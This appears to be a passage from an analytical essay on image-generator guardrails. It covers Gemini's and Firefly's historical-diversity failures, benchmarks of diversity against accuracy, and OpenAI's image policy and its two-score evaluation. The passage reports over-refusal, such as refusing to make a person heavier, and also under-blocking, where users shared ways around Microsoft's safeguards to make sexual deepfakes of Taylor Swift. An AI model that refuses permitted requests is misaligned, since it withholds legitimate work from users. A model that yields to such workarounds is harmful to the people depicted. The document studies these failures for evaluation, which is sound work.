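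In *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Albergotti (2024) tried prompts like those that had embarrassed Google. Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. He also asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man. One of the four pictures matched, and the others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. This failure is more basic than drawing Black Vikings, because the user had specified both the ethnicity and the sex.

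Users of Adobe Firefly had complained since May 2023, nine months before the Gemini scandal, that they had trouble getting images of white people. One was trying to draw an elderly white man for a comic. After the scandal, a user on Adobe's forum described in *Firefly historical image generation* (2024) trying to make a picture of Edgar Allan Poe for a media class, failing to get a white man, and using a picture from the internet instead. Adobe had less publicity than Google, so the complaints attracted little notice.

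Adobe replied that these pictures were "inadvertently off base" and that it could correct such problems through retraining or by adjusting filters. It added that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". A company can legitimately set that limit, but Firefly still returned pictures for these prompts, and users couldn't tell from the pictures that their requests were outside the tool's purpose.

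Both cases count against Platformer's suggestion, made on the day of the pause, to train models on more diverse pictures. Platformer pointed to Adobe, which had paid photographers to take thousands of such pictures for Firefly. Less than three weeks later, Albergotti's article showed that Firefly had made the same mistakes as Gemini despite this careful sourcing. Platformer also suggested tailoring pictures to each user. This might help with a request for "a doctor", but not with one for a German soldier in 1943, because the user's background has no bearing on who fought for Germany.

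### Foresight, testing or politics

Mitchell blamed a lack of foresight. Depicting history is an obvious use of an image generator, but she thought Google had not worked through how people would use the tool in different contexts. It applied one approach to everything, which worked well for images of doctors but produced absurd images of Nazis. She thought the developers had largely got one step right, because they recognised the risk of showing too many white people in neutral or positive roles.

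Mitchell guessed that the gap arose because the staff who were best at imagining how people would use Gemini had too little power over its design. She based this partly on her own experience at Google, where people earned promotions and raises by launching products. She wrote in her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Oversight of AI* (2024), that "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". Her account may be biased, since she has a history with the company and specialises in this kind of foresight, but it fits what Google published about its pre-launch testing.

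Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, blamed insufficient testing. The best argument for his view is that the public found the fault quickly, with short, ordinary prompts. A tester trying prompts based on a school history textbook could have found it in an afternoon. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, similarly told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to solve it in the time available.

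Other critics blamed the company's politics. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argued that Gemini's behaviour came from an extreme left-wing outlook in Google's culture. His evidence went beyond image generation and included Gemini's refusal to promote meat. The errors also leaned in one direction. The pictures that spread did not show Black historical figures, such as Zulu warriors, as white, and the refusals that people complained about concerned white people. Random carelessness would probably have produced a more even mix of errors.

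The political explanation could be true even if nobody planned the results. Thompson suggested that, on the kindest interpretation, Google's managers wanted to build products without being yelled at. If so, an employee who saw a strange picture of the founding fathers might have decided not to mention it.

Albergotti thought the similar errors at Adobe weakened this account, because Adobe has a more traditional culture and much less employee activism. That is a fair objection to a cause peculiar to Google, but a weaker one to a cause common to the industry, since Adobe, Google and Meta are all large American technology companies that worry about the same criticism. The pictures of Black Nazis are harder to explain politically. A wish for diversity explains why Google tuned for variety, but putting Black men in Nazi Germany's army serves no political programme.

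Albergotti thought the problem was technical. He argued that language models struggled to tell when their designers wanted variety and when they wanted accuracy, and that more capable models would do better. But a chatbot of early 2024 could probably have said who signed the Declaration of Independence. The difficulty was getting the system to use that knowledge when it chose whom to draw, and someone first had to notice that this was needed.

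Google's internal records could show which account is right:

- **Foresight:** historical scenes would be missing from the developers' list of expected uses, and so from their tests.
- **Testing:** the scenes would be on the list, but nobody ran them, or nobody ran them again after the last round of tuning. Raghavan's remark that the model grew more cautious "over time" gives this some support, because earlier test results don't describe a model that has since changed.
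- **Politics:** people would have seen the pictures before the launch and approved them, or someone would have objected and a manager would have overruled the objection.

Refusal rates for paired prompts, such as "a white family" and "a Black family", would also help. A large gap that the developers had measured and accepted would favour the political explanation. In early March 2024 a congressional committee asked Google's parent company for documents about Gemini's image moderation, including those on promoting diversity, and for interviews with two directors. Raghavan's explanation contains no test results or internal history, so on the public evidence poor foresight and poor testing are the more likely causes. They are hard to separate because testers can only run prompts that somebody thinks of.

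### Mitchell's chart of people and contexts

Mitchell had developed a chart years earlier to help developers think of such cases, and her Senate testimony describes its layout. The columns are for people, divided into users and those affected, with each group split into intended and unintended. Unintended users include malicious actors and people the developers forgot. Those affected can include people in the training data and people on whom someone uses the technology.

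The rows list contexts of use, which can be intended, unintended or out of scope. Mitchell expects beneficial technology in the intended row and problematic technology in the unintended row. The unintended row covers harmful contexts and those the developers did not model. Out-of-scope contexts are those where the system won't work. The developers have to fill in every cell.

The table below applies these categories to four requests, with one request per row. The entries are illustrations, not Mitchell's own.

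| Request | Intended use | Unintended use | Out of scope | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | A clinic illustrates a leaflet | A seller of fake pills invents a doctor to endorse them | A guide to performing real surgery | Doctors and patients whom the pictures never show |
| "a white veterinarian with a dog" | An author illustrates a character | A propagandist makes a series in which only white people have skilled jobs | A true likeness of a vet whom the model has never seen | Vets of other ethnicities |
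| "a German soldier in 1943" | A teacher makes a worksheet | A neo-Nazi group makes a recruiting poster | Evidence of what a real unit wore | The teacher's pupils; families of the regime's victims |
| A sexual image of a named singer | None | Someone wants to humiliate her | None, because the model can draw it | The singer |

The intended uses suggest how a guardrail should handle each request. The system should vary the doctor's appearance, because the clinic left the details open, and draw the veterinarian as described. The soldier should look right for 1943, without the heroic lighting the recruiter would like. The singer's row lists no intended use, so the system should refuse that request.

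If Google's developers had filled in the third row, they would have had a historical prompt to test and a reason to test it. The chart can also improve measurement, because Mitchell recommends scoring a system separately for each group and context. If 5% of prompts about people were historically specific, a system that got all of those wrong and everything else right would score 95% overall but 0% on the historical prompts.

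The chart has two limits. Mitchell suggests that a system could work out whether a request is ambiguous or malicious, but the teacher and the neo-Nazi type the same five words, so the prompt alone can't distinguish them. The chart also omits any use that the person filling it in doesn't think of, though "historical pictures" is an easy entry to think of and covers a request for a picture of Edgar Allan Poe.

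Mitchell is right that developers can list broad kinds of use even when they can't list prompts. Companies might object that a general-purpose tool has too many uses to map, but in her testimony she dismisses "general purpose" as a myth, or a way of not being clear. Still, a chart of uses for an image generator meant for the whole world will be very large.

### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

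The request in the last row of the table had caused a scandal just before Google's launch. In late January 2024, sexual and violent AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the anonymous message board 4chan and X. One post reportedly drew more than 47 million views before its removal. The disinformation research firm Graphika traced the images to a 4chan community. Members of a Telegram group had also discussed ways around the safeguards on Microsoft's image generators. Observers believed that Microsoft's tools had produced the images, and the company changed the image model in its Designer app to prevent further abuse.

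This was under-blocking. In *Time*, Mitchell traced it to "this same failure to build robust models for foreseeable use" that she saw in Gemini. The comparison is partly convincing. The misuse was clearly foreseeable, since sexual deepfakes of celebrities were a well-known problem by then and OpenAI's testers had described months earlier how harmless words could stand in for forbidden ones.

But Microsoft had foreseen the use, at least in general terms, since Designer already had safeguards against objectionable pictures. It had not anticipated the wording that would get past them. Even if a developer fills in the singer's row of the chart correctly, people who share their successful prompts can still get past its safeguards. Gemini's users, however, came across its historical errors by accident, using very plain wording. Mapping uses in advance would therefore have helped Google more than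 Microsoft, which also needed testers who behaved like the people on Telegram.

The two failures also came to light differently. Google learned about Gemini's quickly because users disliked the pictures and complained. Anyone who obtained a sexual image of Swift from Designer had got what they wanted and had no reason to report it. Swift, the person harmed, was not a user and could object only once the pictures were public. A private individual with no fans might never find out. A company that relies on complaints from its users will therefore hear about over-refusals and wrong images much sooner than about under-blocking, which is a good reason to include a column for people affected.

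X's emergency measure was as blunt as Google's a month later. On 27 January, X blocked searches for Swift's name, including those by people looking for her music, and restored them two days later.

### How people returned to Gemini

On 28 August 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024), Google announced that Gemini would draw people again, using a new model called Imagen 3. The company began with an early-access version in English for paying subscribers. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red teaming and "clear product principles".

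Google answered Brin's complaint directly with better evaluation sets, but it is harder to judge whether it also answered Mitchell's. The announcement spells out only one principle, that users should remain in control of the creative process. This would favour drawing the white veterinarian as requested, but it doesn't settle what "a Viking" should look like. Google included no scores for historical prompts in the announcement, so outsiders had to test the fix themselves.

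The new version still refused photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. The ban on minors makes some terrible pictures much harder to get, but it also prevents a teacher from getting a drawing of a class of ten-year-olds.

Releasing people generation in stages gave Google a chance to learn about unexpected requests from a smaller group before everyone could make them. 9to5Google (2024) reported that all Gemini users had Imagen 3 by 9 October, but free accounts still couldn't generate people. In *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, Li later found the feature working on only some of the free accounts he checked. Ryan dated its arrival to February 2025, a year after the pause that Hassabis had expected to last a few weeks.

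## 2024 to 2026: Measuring variety and historical accuracy separately

A company could avoid repeating Gemini's embarrassment over historical pictures by dropping its correction for variety, but then almost every doctor in its images might be a white man again. To judge such a guardrail, researchers had to test both whether a system varies people when the request doesn't specify who they are and whether the same system depicts them accurately when the historical setting determines who they were.

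Three Google researchers, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, described half of this problem in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022), sixteen months before the Gemini failure. They warned that a model is likely to fill gaps in an under-specified request with whatever was common in its training data, so "a boss addressing workers" may well produce a male boss.

The researchers proposed two ways to handle ambiguous prompts. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture is as vague as the words. For example, a boss might be drawn as a stick figure or from behind. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of pictures that covers the possible readings, so the user sees many different bosses. The researchers thought a varied set would usually be more practical, because many ambiguities in language have no visual equivalent.

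Both approaches require the picture to show whatever the user did specify. If someone asks for eight tall buildings, the viewer should be able to count eight. The requirement is harder to apply to "the founding fathers", where the user specifies ethnicity only by implication.

### The cost of a diversity instruction

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much accuracy image generators lose when given a diversity instruction. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, list historical events from different periods and cultures, and groups of people who took part in each. Their software searched Wikipedia for evidence about the participants, and GPT-4o used the results to label which racial groups or sexes were present and which was the most common. The final test had 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender.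 Two people checked 130 of the labelled cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of the participants' faces, with and without a diversity instruction. One version of the instruction asked for people from diverse groups, and the other said that anyone could have the role, whatever their sex or skin colour. A program called FairFace sorted the faces into two sexes and seven racial groups. Gemini wasn't in the test because Google had paused its ability to generate pictures of people.

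The table gives DALL-E 3's scores on the race cases. Ranges cover the two wordings of the instruction.

| Prompt | Accuracy on the most common group | Accuracy on all groups present |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 77% | 65% |
| Diversity instruction | 72% | 56–57% |
| Same, and a language model thinks step by step | 78–79% | 63–65% |
| Same, and a language model first recalls the facts | 77–80% | 61–66% |
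| Same, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 78–81% | 69% |

These percentages overstate how accurate the pictures were. Each picture's score is the share of the seven racial groups that it gets right, and a group that is correctly absent counts as right. If the participants were mostly white and the picture shows mostly Black people, it is wrong about those two groups but right about the other five, so it scores 71% for the most common group. If every event and every picture had a single most common group, a model that chose the wrong one every time would also score 71%. DALL-E 3's 72% under the diversity instructions is barely higher.

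DALL-E 3's 77% accuracy without the instructions isn't impressive either. FairFace treats East Asian and Southeast Asian as separate groups, so some of the errors may be confusions between the two. The baseline may also include some diversity, since OpenAI had set up DALL-E 3's rewriter to give people varied attributes. Stable Diffusion's accuracy on the groups present fell less, from 64% to between 59% and 61%, perhaps because it was worse at following instructions in general.

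Retrieving facts first more than made up for the lost accuracy. Wan and colleagues describe accuracy on which racial groups were present as improving by more than 22%, a relative increase; the score rose by about 12 percentage points. They concluded that step-by-step thinking was of limited use, because a model could correctly note that only men took part in an event and then plan to add women anyway. On race, however, step-by-step thinking recovered most of the lost accuracy. The gender results are less reliable because one row for DALL-E 3 exactly repeats Stable Diffusion's figures, apparently through a copying error.

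The test also favours systems that look up facts. The one tested searched Wikipedia in the same way as the software used to produce the answer key, so it would tend to repeat any mistakes in the key. And because all the cases are historical, the scores don't measure whether such a system still varies the people it depicts when asked for "a doctor".

### Errors that no diversity instruction caused

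A plain image model can also get history wrong. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) tested three open models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, on 100 everyday activities in ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. They generated ten pictures for each combination of model, activity and period, or 30,000 in all. The prompts were simple, such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century", and none asked for diversity.

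A language model listed objects that would be anachronistic, such as headphones, and three image-analysis models then voted on whether each one appeared in the picture. This method flagged 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century, including one with a vacuum cleaner, and 25% of its pictures of the 1930s, including one with a laptop. These rates are rough, because the automatic verdicts matched human judgement 75% of the time. Stable Diffusion 3 apparently associated "listening to music" with headphones so strongly that it drew them despite the date, an error that removing a diversity instruction would not fix.

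Explicit requests didn't always help either. About 93% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of the 17th century looked like engravings, and 83% still did when the researchers asked for photorealism.

The study's results on people are harder to interpret because no one has reliable records of who did each activity in each century worldwide. The researchers instead had GPT-4o estimate the likely mix. They could check its estimates against real statistics for only three subjects, and only by continent rather than race. The average error in those checks was under 5 percentage points. Compared with the estimates, FLUX.1 drew too many men cooking and, for the 17th and 18th centuries, too many women in education. All three models generally drew too many white people, though less so for the 21st century.

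The prompt "A person farming in the 17th century" specifies a time but not a place. A Chinese farmer and a French farmer are both accurate, so the researchers can't object to the ethnicity shown in a single picture, only to the mix over many pictures. They offer their estimates as one way to evaluate a model, not as the correct way to depict the past.

### When differences between groups matter

A guardrail designer would like to know whether a model can tell open requests from settled ones. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* tests something close to this in language models, using text questions. In half the questions, the right answer treats two groups differently, for example because American law permits discrimination in some circumstances. In the other half, it treats them equally.

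*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) uses two scores. Among the questions where the groups differ, let $A$ be the number where the model picks the right group, $B$ the number where it picks the wrong one, and $C$ the number where it sees no difference. Among the questions where the groups should be equal, let $D$ and $E$ be the numbers where the model wrongly favours one group or the other. Then

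$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 "different" questions correctly but also answers "different" to 600 of 1,000 "equal" ones. Its difference awareness is 0.9, but its contextual awareness is only 900/1,500, or 0.6. A single average would hide how often the model answers "different". Researchers could score an image generator on the same two measures with a mix of prompts like "a German soldier in 1943" and "a doctor". A generator that added variety to both would do badly on the soldier prompts.

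The test has fewer independent cases than questions. The questions about legal discrimination come from 66 situations, each reworded about 15 times. If a model treats every rewording of a situation alike, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 unrelated questions.

A later study of ten language models, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), uses only questions about how groups ought to be treated. It leaves out questions that depend on facts about the world, because a wrong answer might come from ignorance instead of poor judgement. That is reasonable for a study of judgement, but depicting the founding fathers accurately depends on facts. A developer could separate the two causes by asking the chat model who signed the Declaration of Independence and then asking the whole system to draw the signers. If the answer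 is right but the picture is wrong, the error didn't come from the chat model's ignorance.

A correction for variety can also add people to pictures that shouldn't contain any, as when the early DALL-E 3 rewriter added human onlookers to a kingdom of potatoes. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tests for this in an image model retrained to spread its pictures across racial groups and sexes. In one example with the prompt "bookkeeper", the original model's 16 pictures showed 12 white and 4 Latino people, while the retrained model's showed people from five groups. The researchers also made eight pictures for each of 80 prompts about subjects such as landscapes, food and empty rooms. People appeared in 1.6% of the retrained model's pictures and 2.2% of the original's, so the training had not made the model add people to these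 scenes.

### OpenAI's measures of variety

OpenAI published its own tests of both abilities in March 2025, in the safety document for GPT-4o's image generator. To test variety it used under-specified requests such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and made 20 pictures for each prompt. These are the results for pictures of one person:

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 86% / 14% | 79% / 21% |
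| Prompts that produced both sexes in 20 pictures | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| People classed as white | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race in 20 pictures | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o did better on every measure, though it still drew nearly four men for every woman. A prompt counts as varied if even one of its 20 pictures differs from the rest, so the test is easy to pass. If each picture had a 5% chance of showing a woman, 64% of prompts would still produce at least one. Most people who ask for a doctor make far fewer than 20 pictures, so they would be less likely to see a woman.

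Entropy measures how evenly the pictures are spread. If $p_k$ is the share of pictures in class $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two classes, $H$ is 0 when every picture belongs to one class and 1 when the split is even. For GPT-4o's overall shares of 79% men and 21% women,

$$H = -(0.79 \log_2 0.79 + 0.21 \log_2 0.21) \approx 0.27 + 0.47 = 0.74$$

OpenAI reported 0.27. (That it equals the first term of the sum appears to be a coincidence, since the other results don't show the same match.)

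The likely explanation is that OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged the results. If five of ten prompts always produced men and the other five always produced women, the overall split would be even and the pooled entropy would be 1, but the entropy of each prompt would be 0, and so would the average. When each prompt has the same number of pictures, averaging by prompt can never give a higher figure than pooling all the pictures.

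GPT-4o's other figures fit this explanation. If 46% of prompts produced both sexes, the other 54% had an entropy of 0, and the mixed prompts would then average 0.27/0.46, or about 0.59. A split of 17 people of one sex and 3 of the other would give roughly that entropy. For race, OpenAI also reported a lower entropy (0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the overall shares imply (about 0.53). The company wrote that it computes class shares for sets of pictures made from the same prompt, but it didn't describe the averaging, so this explanation remains an inference.

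If the inference is right, the lower number is more useful because it suggests that GPT-4o drew some kinds of people almost always as men and others almost always as women. That pattern can't be seen from the overall 79%. A company could bring the overall figure to 50% by making every nurse a woman and every builder a man.

### The test for history

OpenAI tested accuracy with prompts for which it expected no variation, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The score is the percentage of the time that the people shown had the attributes OpenAI expected. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%, which OpenAI described as saturating the test, meaning little room for improvement remained.

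OpenAI did not publish the full list of prompts or say how many there were. The choice of prompts matters a great deal, because DALL-E 3 scored 92% on this test but much worse on the one by Wan and colleagues. The scores aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI's test covers only groups it considered uniform, while Wan and colleagues' test also includes events in which several groups took part. A crowd of 1940s German soldiers, which could accurately include some Indian volunteers, would not fit OpenAI's test.

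Still, GPT-4o beat DALL-E 3 on both variety and accuracy, which is good evidence that a generator can improve on both at once. The loss of accuracy that Wan and colleagues found came from giving the same instruction for every prompt. A system that can tell which requests are open can avoid that loss, except when it misjudges a request.

The accuracy test applies only when the user hasn't specified who should appear. If the user has, OpenAI expects the model to comply "even if that means being historically inaccurate". A director planning a production with a Black George Washington should therefore get that image. The rule is easy to state and leaves the decision with the user, and it would have prevented Adobe Firefly's failure to draw an old white man on request. It also lets someone deliberately make a false historical picture, so any grounds for refusing that have to come from another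 part of the policy.

### What recent generators draw by default

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 has no figures on demographic variety or historical accuracy. Readers have to rely on outside researchers for evidence about newer models, and these researchers usually test a model some months after its release and may publish after the company has replaced it.

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as available on 28 January 2026. He used four prompts with almost no detail about the person: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model made 400 pictures per prompt. Software classified 95.9% of the people in Google's pictures and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's as white. It classified no one in Google's 1,600 pictures as Black or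 Asian.

The models had opposite gender defaults. Google's pictures were 93.7% women, and OpenAI's were 70.6% men. Small changes in wording had a large, probably unintended effect on OpenAI's model: "a human being" produced 99.2% men, while "someone" produced 72.5% women.

These results look worse than OpenAI's figure of 67% white for GPT-4o a year earlier. But Balestrio tested a different model with different prompts, and he used APIs, which may not rewrite prompts as a chat assistant does. So the results don't prove that OpenAI's progress was lost, but they show that its newer model could still produce very uniform pictures when the prompt gave no details. Google's result would make sense if the company had weakened its correction after February 2024, though the pictures alone can't confirm this.

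In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Imagen 4 Fast prompts with more information, using 50 occupations, 50 American places and 50 surnames, chosen to include some with high shares of each racial group. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each and compared the results with US census data. They did the same for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell.

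Only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 pictures, about 1%, showed someone classed as Black. Its pictures of "a person from Baltimore" greatly over-represented white people. Imagen produced too few pictures of Black people for every prompt where they make up more than 5% of the real group. The classifier, another Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed fairly well with human judges overall but had particular trouble classifying Hispanic people, so the results for Black people are easier to trust than those for Hispanic people.

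Mucher and colleagues compared whole distributions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the real share for each group. Imagen's average distance was 0.31, so about 31 of every 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the census. Flux Schnell's was about the same. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census at 0.45, but it also produced the most varied skin tones. The best model therefore depends on whether the goal is to match a population or to show a wide range of people.

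Newer models aren't necessarily better on this point. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares images from successive versions of Stable Diffusion with the American workforce and finds that the models under-represent women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. The largest gaps are in occupations with nearly equal numbers of men and women, where the models match neither the workforce nor an equal split, even though the two targets are almost the same.

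### Who should appear when the user doesn't say

Researchers agree more about how to measure a default than about what it should be. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) leaves open what the ratio of women to men should be. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its figures do not imply a single correct balance. But an image generator will produce some ratio regardless, because each picture of a lawyer has to show a particular person.

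**Population shares.** OpenAI based its hidden edits of 2022 on the world's population, while *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses the people who hold each job in the United States today. A company that matches real figures doesn't have to invent a target, but it does have to choose a population, and Asian people make up a far larger share of the world's population than of the United States'. Real figures also preserve the results of past exclusion. Mucher and colleagues note that only 5% of American lawyers are Black, and they describe a schoolgirl who asks for "a lawyer" six times and gets a white man every time. If a generator matched the 5% exactly, six pictures would include no Black lawyer about 74% of the time.

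Entropy is highest when every group has an equal share, and the training method tested on "bookkeeper" pushes a model towards covering every group. Equal shares avoid treating any one group as the norm, but the result depends on how the groups are defined. Three of FairFace's seven categories are East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, so equal shares would make 43% of the people Asian. A list with only White, Black, Asian and Hispanic would make it 25%, and there is no special reason to consider either figure fair.

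OpenAI's eventual goal is for pictures to reflect the user's location when the prompt doesn't specify what the people look like. Mucher and colleagues suggest that some school districts may want this too. It would suit a clinic in Lagos that needs a leaflet, but a user's location is a poor guide to what the picture is about. When researchers used a Pakistani phone number to request pictures of a politician, 86% of the images contained a Pakistani flag, according to *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*. Someone in Pakistan writing about French politics would have to correct that each time. Matching local demographics can also leave out local minorities.

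A generator could show an intended ideal, with professions as they might look if representation were more equal. The schoolgirl example is the best argument for this, especially if children learn from such pictures who can become a lawyer. Mucher and colleagues describe this option without endorsing it. But someone has to choose the ideal, and people disagree about it. A picture that is encouraging in a careers leaflet could also mislead in a report on who practises law today.

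Fixed targets of any kind face a legal objection in the United States. The Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and Mucher and colleagues argue that a public institution that required AI companies to meet demographic targets might be compelling them to express a message. They therefore recommend measuring and publishing the demographic shares and letting schools and other buyers decide what they want. This objection concerns demands by public institutions, so it doesn't help a private company choose its own default.

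A company can make the choice less important by returning several pictures at once, as Hutchinson and colleagues proposed, or by letting users set their own preferences, as OpenAI does. It can also tell users what it has done. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite research suggesting that people accept diversity more readily when the system is open about it and puts it in context. OpenAI announced in July 2022 that DALL-E 2 would vary the people it drew, but it did not show users the words it added to their prompts.

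## March 2025: Written policies tested for both kinds of error

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, built into GPT-4o. With its earlier generator, DALL-E 3, the company had tried to refuse whole categories of pictures, including all pictures of public figures. It now allowed many of these and tried to refuse only harmful uses. This is harder because the guardrail has to assess a picture's purpose as well as its content. OpenAI tested the new rules both for failing to block harmful images and for refusing acceptable requests, so readers could see how reducing one error affected the other.

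### From banned categories to context

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. These refusals, presumably intended to avoid offence, implied that there was something wrong with being heavy or looking Asian.

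ChatGPT could now draw adult public figures, which OpenAI hoped would allow pictures for education, history, satire and political speech. OpenAI applied the same limits as for edits of realistic photographs, so it still tried to block pictures that broke its policies, such as erotic or hateful ones. It also tried to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors. Public figures who didn't want to appear could opt out. Jang preferred an opt-out list because it meant OpenAI didn't have to decide who was important enough to protect.

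Opting out is easy for a politician with a staff, but harder for a minor celebrity who doesn't know the model can draw her. It is also little use to most private people, because the model can't draw them from a name but can if a user uploads their photograph.

OpenAI let users generate hateful symbols in a critical, educational or otherwise neutral context, as long as the picture didn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. The teacher who wants a German soldier for her worksheet can therefore have the swastika on his cap badge. The rule also permits many ambiguous pictures, because it excludes only clear praise or endorsement. OpenAI generally allowed violence in art and fiction too, but tried to block graphic, photorealistic violence in certain contexts. It added stricter protections for users it believed to be under 18.

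OpenAI conceded that users could still bully people with pictures whose meaning only the victim would understand. Checking the prompt and the picture can't detect an insult that depends on something that happened at school last week. The company relied on people to report such abuse.

OpenAI kept a blanket rule for living artists. The model could imitate some artists when a prompt named them, so the company made it refuse requests for a living artist's style. "In the style of Matisse" was acceptable because Matisse is dead. Enforcing the rule requires checking whether the artist is alive, which is easy for famous painters and much harder for an illustrator with a small following. A user might also describe a style without naming anyone.

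OpenAI was strictest about children. Users could not edit an uploaded photograph of a child, though they could ask for a realistic picture of an invented child. The company promised to consider later whether it could safely allow such edits. It also compared all uploads with known child abuse images, using software from the child-safety organisation Thorn. When it confirmed a match, it banned the account and reported the image to NCMEC, the American centre that receives such reports.

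### The Model Spec

OpenAI's image rules draw on its *Model Spec*, a more general document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version, in force at the launch, begins with three goals: to release, in stages, models that empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational damage. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI also embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, though it still ruled out detailed instructions for building a bomb.

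The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarised that version's content rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI prohibited only sexual content involving minors outright, and the model could not transform such material even when a user supplied it. Looser restrictions on dangerous information and sensitive personal data let the model transform what a user had provided. The model could produce erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. OpenAI was stricter about images and tried to prevent erotic ones generally.

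OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can change. The ban on sexual images of children is a hard rule. Drawing George Washington as white works like a default, since a user can ask for a Black Washington.

OpenAI gave several reasons for writing so much down instead of trusting a capable model to work out the right behaviour. A public document lets people tell whether an odd result is a fault or a deliberate choice, which nobody outside Google could do when Gemini produced its images of the founding fathers. Models rarely know the user's full situation, written rules make their decisions more consistent, and greater intelligence doesn't settle disagreements about values.

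The company compared the Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to interpret it. It also conceded that training can never cover the many unusual contexts that appear only at scale. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples. These tests can show that a model ignores a rule, but a few examples are weak evidence of how it handles rare requests.

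OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Image requests can contain such premises too, such as a request for a photograph of a battle that never took place.

A larger revision on 29 October 2026 organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness means understanding what people intend instead of just following instructions literally. OpenAI hopes this will help models in unfamiliar situations.

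The revision also added a section on considering context carefully, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes. In an example from the Spec, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference the person mentioned earlier if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. An image generator that followed the same principle could treat "a German soldier in 1943" as part of a history lesson and tell the teacher it had done so.

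In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same basic order of authority. He complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and didn't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, this is a serious weakness, because designers don't need an example to know that a recruiting poster for neo-Nazis is unacceptable, and OpenAI had written in March that its examples usually involved hard prompts near a decision boundary.

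The Spec covers only the model. OpenAI's usage policies, monitoring and enforcement also apply to the product, so a separate check may block a picture that the Spec allows. The company acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the revised Spec.

### Two scores for one guardrail

GPT-4o's image generator had most of the layers described earlier, starting with a chat model that could refuse a request. But classifiers, not a reasoning model, checked the user's text and any uploaded images. Other classifiers checked the finished picture for child abuse material, and a reasoning model checked it for other violations.

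OpenAI measured the whole system with two scores:

- **not_unsafe** measures how often the system avoids producing an image that violates the policy. A higher score means less under-blocking.
- **not_overrefuse** measures how often the system avoids refusing a request that the policy allows. A higher score means less over-refusal.

Either score alone is easy to maximise, because a system can refuse every request to avoid producing forbidden images, or accept every request to avoid refusing permitted ones.

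OpenAI ran three tests, each with and without the chat model's refusals. For the first, outside red teamers tried to get around the guardrails, and the company turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. For the second, it generated thousands of synthetic conversations to probe each part of its policy. The third used text prompts that reflected real-world use.

| Test | Chat model can refuse? | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
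|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | No | 0.955 | 0.941 |
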